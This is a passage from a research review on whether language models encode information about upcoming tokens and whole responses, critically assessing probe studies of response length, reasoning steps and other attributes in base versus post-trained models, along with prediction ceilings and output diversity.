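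They then trained linear readers similar to those in *Future Lens* to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and checked which features the readers relied on. If pre-caching made later tokens readable, the readers should have relied more on features with high ratios. But the correlation between a feature's ratio and the readers' reliance on it was negative at every distance. Features that mainly affect the next prediction were more useful for predicting later tokens than features with mainly delayed effects.

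Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It applies best to the kind of lookahead they measured, which a linear probe can detect within a few tokens. A feature that records an unclosed bracket may be essential fifty tokens later but be of little use for predicting the next five. The ratio also describes the finished model, and only approximates how the feature arose in training. Still, the result separates predicting later text from preparing for it, which probe studies can easily confuse. An activation may predict the next few tokens well even if the model has not prepared for them, and a feature that does prepare for later text may add little to the probe's score.

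*Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. It compares the original Llama 3.2 1B with a version that received extra training to predict the next token from its early layers. Linear probes predicted upcoming tokens better from the second model's activations, including tokens two and three places ahead, although the advantage shrank with distance. The extra training objective did not require activations to predict those later tokens.

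### When prediction requires a longer view

Most of the lookahead described so far has been short. Looking further ahead is useful for some kinds of text, because two situations can have the same next-token probabilities but different futures. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts in the middle and sees 0 then 1 knows that the next bit is random and the one after it is 0. For an observer who sees 1 then 0, the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability ¾.

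An ideal predictor has to distinguish these cases to get the following token right. A transformer could in principle ignore the difference at first and work it out from the earlier tokens when it matters. To test this, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the ideal predictor's beliefs about the state of the source, which determine the probability of every possible continuation.

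Distances between situations in this map matched distances between the ideal beliefs closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched differences in next-token probabilities poorly (0.31). The networks had kept information about the future that they did not need for predicting the next token. This information was spread across the layers, and the last layer did not contain all of it. A probe on a single layer may therefore miss some of the information in a model.

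Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked how far ahead such information reaches. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-3 from scratch, compressed their activations into a limited set of codes, and measured how much the code for the prompt reduced uncertainty about the code at each generated token. On sentences from an artificial grammar, this measure fell to about a fifth of its starting value after ten tokens.

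On a path-finding task, information about later output did not fade in the same way. The model read a shuffled list of connections between points and had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For routes with two points in between, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to solving the problem backwards from the goal.

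The prompt's activations also contain the list of connections, so they would hold some information about the route even if the model had not solved anything. A further test accounted for this by using problems with two correct routes and one decoy that shared no intermediate points. When the model had written one correct route, the prompt's activations held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. A simple copy of the list should not favour either, so the model had probably worked out part of the solution before writing it. On longer routes, the ratio was only 1.45, and the share of problems the model solved fell from 92 to 60 percent.

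This result is more favourable to next-token training than Bachmann and Nagarajan's, in which next-token training failed on a path-finding task. The two studies used different graphs, and neither result necessarily applies to ordinary text. Together they suggest that next-token training produces long-range lookahead when the task requires it and training finds the solution.

### Objectives that ask for more lookahead

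Models trained only to predict the next token encode less recoverable information about later tokens than they could. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of about 1.5 billion parameters, some to predict only the next token and others to also predict several later tokens or their own later activations. Linear probes generally recovered later tokens better from the second group, but that group was worse at predicting the next token. At this size, there seems to be a trade-off between encoding later tokens and predicting the next one.

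The extra lookahead also helped on Countdown, a planning task in which a model combines numbers through a series of equations to reach a target. Models trained with next-token prediction solved 46.4 percent of problems with new targets. The best version of Czinczoll and colleagues' method solved 56.7 percent, and the best of the older multi-token methods solved 58.9 percent. However, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between next-token and multi-token training in their smaller models.

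These results matter for comparing base and post-trained models because base models can have different pretraining objectives. Czinczoll and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 learned during pretraining to predict one additional token besides the next one. Such a model could show more lookahead than another base model before any reinforcement learning begins.

### Probing across pretraining checkpoints

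If pretraining creates lookahead, it should appear gradually during pretraining. Researchers could test this on existing models such as Pythia, each of which has 154 public checkpoints, from the untrained network at step 0 to the last checkpoint at step 143,000 (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026). However, studies that use such checkpoints to track information about future tokens in a full-size language model are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from smaller networks or related measurements.

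Shai and colleagues repeated their analysis at several points in training and found that the map of beliefs emerged gradually, with errors shrinking as training went on. Wu and colleagues used checkpoints of Pythia-410M to compare the part of the gradient that comes from the next prediction with the part that comes from later ones, and found that the next-token part was larger throughout. This agrees with their finding that pre-caching plays a minor role in smaller models, although the size of a gradient does not show how much the model eventually learns from it.

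Any study of this kind needs the untrained network as a baseline. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) illustrates why, although its experiment did not involve future text. The researchers added a vector to a model's activations at one of several locations and used a probe to identify which. On a network with 32 billion random weights, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when the labels were shuffled. An untrained network still passes its input forward, and a probe can use that information. A probe for response length might therefore score above chance at step 0 from the wording of the prompt alone.

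The same experiment shows that a probe can decode information from a model before the model uses it to answer questions. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe found the location 98.3 percent of the time, but the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, 89.6 percent of the model's answers were correct. If lookahead develops in the same order, a probe could find it in a base model well before it has much influence on what the model writes.

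### From a few tokens to a whole response

None of this establishes that a base model plans an entire answer. *Future Lens* reached four tokens ahead and the readers on Gemma only slightly further, while the longer horizons came from artificial tasks. Even within one model, lookahead may depend on the text. Ma and Rui used ordinary text as a control for their rhyme probes and conclude that models form these representations selectively, when a couplet requires them.

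Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to decode a whole paragraph before the model wrote it. Their main model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, is post-trained, so the results are only weak evidence about what pretraining alone produces, but they give an idea of how hard the task is. They trained a linear map from the model's activations at the break before a new paragraph to a vector summarising that paragraph, and a decoder turned the vector back into text. On a similarity scale where unrelated text scored 0.20 and a paragraph the model rewrote from the full context scored 0.82, the decoded text averaged 0.55. Text written by a model that had seen only the first five tokens of the real paragraph averaged 0.50, so decoding the activations gave roughly as much information about the paragraph as seeing those five tokens.

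Outlines of the whole answer were even harder to decode. Of the outlines decoded from activations at the end of the prompt, 61 percent had at least a minor match in subject with the answer that followed, but only 24 percent shared even minimal details with it. The question usually makes the subject of the answer clear, so the first figure may reflect little more than a good representation of the prompt.

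Next-token training is therefore enough to make some upcoming text decodable and, on tasks that require it, to make a network prepare for later steps, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only source of lookahead. Testing whether a base model also represents properties of its whole response, such as length or the number of reasoning steps, requires probes for those properties and baselines with access to the prompt.

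## Six response attributes probed in four base and post-trained pairs

Dong and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison of base and post-trained models on this question. They trained probes for six attributes of the response on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and on the post-trained version of each. They conclude that all eight models encode all six attributes, and that the post-trained models encode them better. They also suggest that models learn to plan the content and behaviour of a response in pretraining, but need fine-tuning to plan its structure (its length and number of steps).

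The paper's figures support the claim about structure for length but not for steps. The post-trained models also have different training histories, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### The six tasks

Each task uses two datasets. Dong and colleagues train and test a probe on one, then check whether it generalizes to the other.

| Attribute | What the label records | Datasets | Score from guessing |
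|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Number of tokens in the answer to a general question | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Correlation of 0 |
| Reasoning steps | Number of steps in the solution to a mathematics problem | GSM8K, MATH | Correlation of 0 |
| Character choice | Animal that the model adds to a story | TinyStories, ROCStories | F1 of 0.25 |
| Multiple-choice answer | Option chosen after a short explanation | CommonsenseQA, Social IQA | F1 of 0.2 |
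| Answer confidence | Whether the chosen option is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | F1 of 0.5 |
| Factual consistency | Whether the model's verdict on a statement is right | CREAK, FEVER | F1 of 0.5 |

Length and steps are structure attributes, the animal and the chosen option are content attributes, and the last two are behaviour attributes. "Answer confidence" is a misleading name because the label records only whether the answer is correct, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

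Only the base models received worked examples, two to four for each task. The examples for the story task featured an owl, a rabbit, a puppy and a squirrel. The probe's four classes are the animals that each model mentions most often, so they may differ between a base model and its post-trained version.

The models wrote each answer by always choosing the most probable token. Dong and colleagues discarded answers that were unfinished or longer than 1,000 tokens, as well as solutions with more than eight steps. They also balanced the classes and gave every model the same amount of data. Each reported score is the average over three runs for the best probe from a search over 11 hidden-layer sizes at each of 28 or 32 layers. With more than 300 candidates, the best probe could have come out on top by chance, although the separate validation data should limit this.

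The main text describes activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. According to the appendix, Dong and colleagues also created examples by cutting responses off at random points before the key information and saving the activation at the cut. For reasoning steps, the label in these examples is the number of steps remaining. This complicates the scores, because a probe that can tell whether the model is on step 1 or step 6 can estimate fairly well how many steps are left, even if the activation at the end of the prompt contained no information about the number of steps.

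Each response and its shortened versions went into the same split, so the test data apparently include these easier examples. The paper gives only one correlation for each model and dataset, so it is unclear how much the scores depend on the easier examples.

### Length and reasoning steps

The table gives Spearman correlations for the post-trained model first and the base model second. The length probes were trained on UltraChat and the step probes on GSM8K, so the AlpacaEval and MATH columns show how well the probes generalized to other datasets.

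| Pair | Length, UltraChat | Length, AlpacaEval | Steps, GSM8K | Steps, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.85 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.30 | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.23 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.84 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.57 |

Length was easier to predict from the post-trained model in every pair. The gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.43 on UltraChat and from 0.22 to 0.34 on AlpacaEval, though some of it may come from the difference in prompts and answers. The base models still scored between 0.41 and 0.64 on UltraChat, so probes can predict length to some extent from models without post-training.

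The results for reasoning steps are different. On GSM8K, the post-trained model was clearly ahead only in the two Llama pairs. For Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, the two versions scored within 0.02 of each other, which is about how much scores varied between runs. On MATH, the base model equalled or beat the post-trained one in all four pairs.

These figures contradict Dong and colleagues' general statement that post-trained models show strong linear correlations for structure attributes, that base models show weaker ones, and that the advantage carries over to new datasets. For steps, the base models lead even more often on Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits. They scored higher in three of the four pairs on GSM8K, although two of those differences were small and the third came with large variation between runs. On MATH, the base models scored from 0.53 to 0.59 and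 the post-trained ones from 0.12 to 0.55. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.12 but had a Spearman correlation of 0.47, so its probe probably ranked many solutions correctly but made some extreme predictions on the unfamiliar problems.

The two attributes may differ because a mathematics problem largely determines how many steps its solution needs, whichever version of the model solves it. A question such as "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" doesn't set the length of its answer in the same way, so the length depends more on the model's habits, which post-training changes. If so, the gap in the length results may reflect more regular answers rather than a greater ability to look ahead. The steps result has a similar weakness, since a probe could predict the number of steps in both versions by detecting how hard the problem is.

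### Content and behaviour

For the other four attributes, Dong and colleagues report that probes beat random guessing in both base and post-trained models, including when applied to a new dataset. They take this as evidence that models develop these plans during pretraining. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because the prompt alone may contain enough information to beat it.

The multiple-choice task is the hardest to explain in this way. In one question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The right answer is B only because "populated areas" is listed second. To work out the letter, a small probe would have to compare all five options with the question using a single activation. More plausibly, the model has already made at least part of that comparison. The shortened examples weaken this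 argument, however. One model's explanation reads "he would go to a populated area", and the answer would be easy to predict from an activation saved after those words and before the letter.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a test with much longer explanations, in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasons before choosing one of four options. A quarter of the way through this reasoning, a probe identified the letter the model would choose 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for always guessing the most common letter. The probe's accuracy reached 91.5 percent only at the end.

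Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would later reject, the probe identified that option 79.4 percent of the time, but the final answer only 30.3 percent of the time. The activations therefore contained far more information about the next option mentioned than about the final answer. One of the experiment's planned controls failed, so the paper excludes this result from its main claim. The model is also post-trained, and the questions it answered may have been harder than those in CommonsenseQA. Still, a probe that can decode an answer before a one-sentence explanation may not be able to do so before a long one.

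A probe for answer confidence might only be detecting which questions are difficult. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares linear probes on activations from before the model starts writing with a baseline that uses only the question's word counts. Both predict whether the model will answer a mathematics problem correctly, and both are scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, with the most probable token chosen each time, the probe scored 0.827 and the word-frequency predictor 0.760. Much of the probe's success could therefore come from the wording of the question. When the model answered by majority vote over five attempts, the probe scored much higher than the word-frequency predictor on GSM8K (0.784 against 0.568) but lower on AIME, a set of competition problems (0.765 against 0.840). Activations can contain information about correctness that is hard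 to get from word counts, but this needs to be measured for each dataset. Dong and colleagues compare their classification results only with random guessing.

A probe for factual consistency could score well by detecting whether a statement is true, without any information about what the model will write. The post-trained model discusses a statement, then either supports it or says it is unsure. Its response is labeled correct if it supports a true statement or declines to support a false one. If the model supported every statement, it would be correct exactly when the statement was true, so a probe that detected truth would predict the label perfectly. To rule this out, researchers would need to report how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, separately for true and false statements.

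Probing stories also requires a baseline with access to the text. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested such a baseline on four post-trained models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote 500 stories from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so differences in the prompt could not help predict what would happen. Another language model marked the main events and recorded whether each one changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world of the story. They then probed the activation at the end of each event to predict the kinds of change in the events that followed.

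For at least four events ahead, the probes beat a baseline based on how common each kind of change was. But they significantly beat both of the main text-based predictors only for the next event, by between 0.041 and 0.090 in average precision, a score that runs from 0 to 1. Their success on later events may therefore reflect what a good reader could guess from the story so far. Jung and colleagues point out that a text-based predictor can miss information that the text contains, so a small advantage does not prove that the activation contains information that the text lacks.

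### Layers and positions

Dong and colleagues also compared probes at different layers. Structure attributes were hard to decode in the early layers, easiest in the middle and somewhat harder again near the end. Content attributes were easiest to decode in later layers, while behaviour attributes were about equally decodable in all but the first few. Probe scores levelled off at about 16 hidden units for structure, 32 for content and 8 for behaviour.

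They argue that gradual improvement across layers points to learned computation rather than simple statistical correlation. The improvement does suggest that the network computes something the probe can use, but this may not be a plan, since a network also needs several layers to work out that a mathematics problem is difficult. The early, simple signal for behaviour attributes is what we would expect if the probes were detecting a question's topic or difficulty.

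In another test, Dong and colleagues applied their probes at evenly spaced points in the response, for animals in TinyStories and correctness in MedMCQA. Scores started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as three phases, in which the model first encodes an overview of the response, then mainly the next few tokens, and finally the outcome clearly again as the context builds up.

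Another possible explanation is how the probes were trained. Dong and colleagues trained them on activations from the start of the response and from the cuts, then reused them at each point. If most cuts fell shortly before the key information, the training data included few examples from the middle, and the probes' scores could drop there even if the information was still present in a different form. Training a separate probe at each point would distinguish the two explanations. The story responses were also only one sentence long, so the three phases would have to fit within that sentence.

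### The models' own estimates

If a model has a plan for its answer, it might be able to describe it. In separate runs, Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens or to name the animal they would introduce, and compared these predictions with the answers the models wrote. The base models did about as well as random guessing or worse, and the post-trained models did only slightly better. The probes did much better than either. Dong and colleagues conclude that models encode more information about their plans than they can explicitly access.

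The comparison favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples of one model's behaviour, whereas a post-trained model has to estimate its response length without any practice. It also has to give the estimate in tokens, a unit that people rarely use when they write about length. The request suits a base model even less, because the model is continuing a document in which someone estimates the length of an answer, and it did not learn in pretraining that the estimate should describe its own output. A model could therefore give poor estimates whether or not it has a plan. The small improvement in post-trained models may mean only that they understand the request better.

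### Model size

Within each of four model families, probe scores for the length and animal attributes improved with model size. Sizes ranged from 1.5 billion parameters, for Qwen2.5-Instruct, to 70 and 72 billion. A larger model from one family could still score lower than a smaller one from another. Dong and colleagues left out the behaviour attributes because the larger models answered too many questions correctly to provide a balanced set of labels.

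The test across model sizes also excluded base models. The smaller ones' context windows were too short for enough worked examples, and the larger ones didn't follow the instructions when given the same prompts. The test therefore cannot show whether the improvement comes from pretraining or post-training. Larger base models might encode more about their answers before any further training, or post-training might have a greater effect on larger models. The test also cannot show whether the gap in length between base and post-trained models grows or shrinks with size. The introduction to an earlier version of the paper describes the trend as one in "fine-tuned model size", but the published version drops that qualification.

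Even for post-trained models, a better score does not necessarily mean more planning. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more features to predict from. They may also follow the prompt more consistently, which would make their answers easier to predict.

### The first-token objection

Dong and colleagues use their *oui* and *yes* example to raise the objection that their probes may succeed only by detecting the first word of the response, which the model has to represent anyway to write it. They reply that their definition excludes such cases and their prompts block them, for example by asking for an explanation before the answer. Their filters also remove stories that mention the animal in the first two words and multiple-choice responses that open with the answer.

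This deals with the most obvious shortcuts, but the answer can still appear very early. One worked example for base models asks how the sanctions against a school treated its efforts to change, and the first option is "ignore". The model explanation begins "The sanctions ignore the school's reform efforts", so the third word names the chosen option. Pal and colleagues' work on GPT-J shows that an activation in a base model can carry information about tokens a few positions ahead. A probe could therefore pass the first-token test through ordinary short-range prediction. A better check would test whether the probe outperforms a predictor trained on the first few words of the response, as Pochinkov and colleagues did for whole paragraphs.

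Dong and colleagues also overstate their reply when they write that their approach helps ensure that probes detect "true emergent planning rather than just correlated input features". Asking for an explanation first changes how the response begins, but the prompt still contains all its clues about difficulty, topic and likely length. Testing the probe on a second dataset does not remove these clues either. A probe that learned to recognise hard problems in GSM8K could also recognise many hard problems in MATH, and would appear to have found a general planning signal. The transfer tests do rule out a probe that works only because of a peculiarity of one dataset.

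### Does the model use the animal that the probe finds?

The objections so far concern what the probe detects. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model uses that information, by repeating the animal experiment and then changing the activations. They took the first sentences of 1,000 TinyStories, used the same kind of prompt, and kept the stories with each model's four most common animals, which usually left 600 or more stories.

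Their probes used only the activation at the last token of the prompt, without any shortened responses. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probes scored about as well as in the original study, so the original result for animals did not depend on the easier examples. Scores were less consistent across the Qwen3 models, close to 0.6 for the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models and below 0.5 for the others.

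Copying the last token's activations from a source prompt into another prompt guarantees that the response begins with the source prompt's first response token. But the response used the source prompt's animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30 percent. The effects were larger in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only one of the original models tested, than in the Qwen3 models, but still within these limits.

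Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the model is unlikely to be planning the animal. But their result counts only against a plan stored entirely at the last position, and the model could store one nearby. The prompt gives the first sentence of the story and then asks for one sentence that "introduces a new animal character". The model processes text from left to right and the request for an animal comes near the end, so any choice made specifically for this task would have to be in the last few positions, probably from the word "animal" onwards. Researchers could replace all of these together and leave the story's first sentence unchanged. If the other animal then appeared, the model had made its choice before writing. If the original animal remained, the model was probably choosing it as it wrote, based on the first sentence.

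Until someone runs that test, the result for animals supports a claim about information but not about planning. Dong and colleagues claim much more in a summary for general readers, saying that AI systems "create secret blueprints before they start writing". A writer follows a blueprint, but in the one task where researchers replaced the activation that supposedly held one, the models mostly wrote what they would have written anyway.

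The experiment has less bearing on the other five attributes. A model that doesn't use information about an animal at the end of the prompt could still use information about length. Merzouk and colleagues' steering experiment suggests that a model can respond to a length signal, but not that it normally relies on one. The comparison between base and post-trained models also remains open, because Hanna and Ameisen patched only post-trained models in this experiment. For the four base models, the only evidence is probe scores. These show that activations carried information related to length, steps and the other attributes before any post-training, but some of it may have been information about the prompt that the probe used to predict the attribute.

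## Response length and the comparison of probe scores

In every pair of models Dong and colleagues compared, probes predicted response length better from the post-trained model than from the base model. Length is also convenient to study further, because researchers can count tokens exactly and sample many answers to the same question. Such studies give two reasons for caution about the gap. A length probe may be relying mostly on information about the question, and the best score it can reach depends on how much a model's answers vary, which post-training changes.

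### What a length probe detects

*When Will the Tokens End?* (Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues, 2025) used nonlinear predictors to predict the remaining length of an answer from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Merzouk and colleagues asked whether a linear probe is enough. They used three post-trained models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3) and seven datasets. Five contain ordinary questions, mostly about mathematics and general knowledge. The other two contain instructions to count up or down between 0 and a number no higher than 300.

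One of their probes predicted the length of the whole answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. On the ordinary questions, its average error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length. Some information about length is therefore linearly readable before these models write anything, although a ratio of 0.88 is only a small improvement on guessing the median.

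The counting tasks show how a probe can do well even when there is no plan to detect. When Llama counted down, the probe's average error was 5.3 tokens, compared with 150.2 for the median. But the prompt includes the starting number, which determines the answer's length, so the probe only had to find that number in the activations.

For ordinary questions, it is harder to say what the probe detects. Merzouk and colleagues looked most closely at Llama's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

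| Predictor of answer length | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the median | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt and the words in it | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other answers to the same question | 34.8 |

For the last row, they sampled ten new answers to each question and used nine to predict the length of the tenth. The resulting error comes almost entirely from the randomness of sampling, so it is close to the lowest error any predictor could achieve from the prompt alone. They estimate that this limit is between 30.0 and 34.8 tokens.

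The wording of the question accounts for half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median (8.2 of 16.4 tokens). The other half could come from information the model has computed about its own answer, or from the difficulty of the problem, since word counts are a poor measure of difficulty.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, provide a stronger test of how well the prompt's wording alone predicts response length. They compared probes on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with DistilBERT, a small, separate language model that reads only the prompt. For mathematics, long documents and chat, DistilBERT achieved between 52 and 79 percent of the best probe's improvement over a constant guess. It did no better than the constant guess on programming problems, which had only 374 training prompts.

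DistilBERT has no access to the larger model's internal state, so a probe could achieve more than half of this improvement without detecting a plan. The rest is not necessarily evidence of a plan either, since a larger model also represents the question better than DistilBERT does.

### Transfer between datasets

If a probe has only learned the typical lengths in one dataset, it should fail on others. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with their second probe, which reads the activation at each position in the answer and predicts how many tokens remain. On new datasets, probes trained on ordinary questions made more accurate predictions than the dataset's own median in 29 of 44 tests. Probes trained on counting did so in 2 of 28 tests, both with training on counting up and testing on counting down.

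The counting probes may have failed because they had learned to read a number from the prompt. The other probes' success is evidence of a more general signal, but the median is an easy baseline to beat. On Llama, for example, a probe trained on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) had an error of 63.6 tokens on GSM8K, which is better than the median's 70.2 but far worse than the 38.8 of a probe trained on GSM8K itself. A signal for difficulty could also transfer this way.

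### Changes during the answer

A probe that reads activations partway through an answer can also use the number of tokens the model has already written. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, predicted this number from activations in the second layer of Llama-2-7B. Their R², the share of the variation in the token count that the predictions account for, was between 0.95 and 0.99. A probe could therefore estimate the remaining length by subtracting the current position from a typical total length.

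Merzouk and colleagues checked for this by comparing their position-by-position probe with a countdown that starts from the estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one at each token. The probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the countdown did better in five, and they were about equal in the remaining two. In most cases, then, the activations gained information about length as the answer developed.

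The probe's estimate changed most strikingly at the word "Wait", which often marks where a model starts to recheck its work. The word appeared 55 times in Qwen3-4B's solutions to GSM8K problems. The estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at these points and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere.

In one example, the probe's estimate jumped from 71 to 277 at the word "Wait", when about 800 tokens remained. Such a jump could mean that the model had registered that it had more to write. But "Wait" also tends to come before long continuations, so the probe may have learned to raise its estimate at that word. The comparison positions can't rule this out because they contained other words. A better test would compare different occurrences of "Wait" to see whether larger jumps come before longer continuations.

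The steering results also need careful interpretation. Adding the probe's direction at layer 24 of Llama lengthened or shortened its answers as intended. At layer 8, however, a modest push towards longer answers with the same direction made them shorter. At layer 16, the same push made 67 percent of answers run to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing results from all three layers.

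The length experiment also had no control with random directions. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a study of Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks, shows why such a control is useful. Steering along the probe's direction changed the probability of a choice by about 17 percent, while steering along random directions changed it by an average of −0.8 percent, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the larger change.

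Merzouk and colleagues show what post-trained models encode about length, but they tested no base models, so they cannot tell whether post-training caused the models to encode it.

### Variation between answers to one prompt

The error of 34.8 tokens in the last row of the table above is not unusual. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and found that their lengths differed from the median for that prompt by an average of 20 to 57 tokens, depending on the model and task type. *CASTILLO* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 7 to 45 percent of the average length for ten answers to the same prompt.

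A few answers can be much longer than the rest. In six examples that Wang and colleagues chose, the longest answer was two to four times the median length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) describes the same pattern in a larger sample of 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

This variation limits any probe at the end of the prompt, and researchers can calculate the limit.

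### The prediction ceiling

Suppose T is the length of an answer and m(x) is the average length of a model's answers to prompt x. The variance of T across all prompts and answers has two parts:

Var(T) = Var(m(x)) + E[Var(T | x)].

The first part is the variation between prompts, because some questions get longer answers on average than others. The second is the variation within prompts, averaged over all prompts. If a predictor f(x) has access only to the prompt, its expected squared error is

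E[(T − f(x))²] = E[Var(T | x)] + E[(m(x) − f(x))²].

A better predictor can reduce the last term to zero by predicting m(x) exactly, but it can't reduce the variation within prompts. Since R² is one minus the squared error divided by Var(T), it follows that

R² ≤ Var(m(x)) / Var(T).

This is the prediction ceiling for R², and its square root is the ceiling for Pearson correlation. A probe's correlation with the lengths of individual answers equals its correlation with the average length for each prompt, multiplied by the Pearson ceiling, because the random variation around each average is unrelated to anything a predictor can compute from the prompt.

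In an invented example, the average answer length for each prompt has a standard deviation of 100 tokens across prompts in both the base and post-trained versions of a model. The lengths of answers to a single prompt have a standard deviation of 60 tokens in the post-trained version and 150 in the base version.

| | Post-trained | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between prompts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
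| Variance within prompts | 3,600 | 22,500 |
| Ceiling on R² | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Ceiling on correlation | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Correlation for a probe that matches the prompt averages at 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The probes in the last row recover the typical length of an answer equally well from both versions. But their scores of 0.77 and 0.50 would look like strong evidence that post-training had improved the information the model encodes about its own answers.

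Researchers can correct for this by estimating the ceiling from repeated answers to each prompt and dividing the probe's correlation by it. They have to account for the noise in an average of only a few answers. With ten answers per prompt, the base model's averages would appear to have a variance of 12,250 instead of 10,000, because they would include a tenth of the variance within prompts. Unless researchers subtracted that tenth, the ceiling would appear to be 0.61 instead of 0.55.

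Another solution is to predict the average length of several answers instead of the length of one. With 16 answers per prompt, the ceilings in the example rise to 0.99 and 0.94, so any misleading gap between probe scores would be small.

Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of label affects a probe's measured error. When they trained and tested a probe on the median length of 16 answers per prompt, its average error was 60.7 tokens for Qwen and 45.8 for Llama. When they trained and tested on the length of a single answer per prompt, the errors rose to 80.9 and 63.3. When they trained on single answers but tested on medians, the errors fell to about 66 and 48. Most of the increase therefore came from noise in the test labels, and training on single answers made the probe only slightly worse.

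Other measures have similar limits. For absolute error, the best prediction is the median for each prompt, and the smallest possible error is the average distance from that median. For labels that fall into classes, such as the animal in a story, the highest possible accuracy is the probability of the most likely class, averaged over prompts.

### What changes under greedy decoding

If the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the variance within prompts is zero and the ceiling rises to 1 for every model. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the formula does not explain the gap in their length scores.

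The difference between the models may still matter. A model that spreads its probability over many tokens is more likely to have near ties for the most probable token, so the length of its greedy answers could vary erratically between prompts. Researchers could check for this by slightly rewording each prompt and measuring how much the length of the greedy answer changes in each model.

### Narrower outputs after post-training

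Several studies confirm that post-trained models vary their answers less. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a "branching factor", which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They calculate it as the exponential of the average entropy of the model's predictions over an answer. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. The drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2.

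Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how output diversity changed through the training stages of Olmo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The Think version reasons at length before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero received reinforcement learning straight after pretraining.

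| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, most of the narrowing happened before reinforcement learning. The base and Instruct versions could therefore have very different ceilings, so a comparison across the reinforcement learning stage alone would usually be safer. But on GSM8K, for example, that stage reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's, so researchers need to measure the variation on the task they are probing.

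Some of the narrowing happens because post-trained models make fewer mistakes, and wrong answers tend to differ from right ones. On mathematics problems, however, 57 to 64 percent of the loss of diversity remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. They sampled every model at the same temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. This temperature was lower than the one recommended for the base model and reduced that model's diversity by about 11 percent. At the recommended temperature, the difference in diversity would have been somewhat larger.

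Narrowing also affects the content of responses. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares stories that begin "Once upon a time" and finds that instruction-tuned models vary features such as the setting much less than their base versions do. If the same is true of the animals in Dong and colleagues' story task, the post-trained model's sampled choice of animal would be easier for a probe to predict, regardless of what the model had planned.

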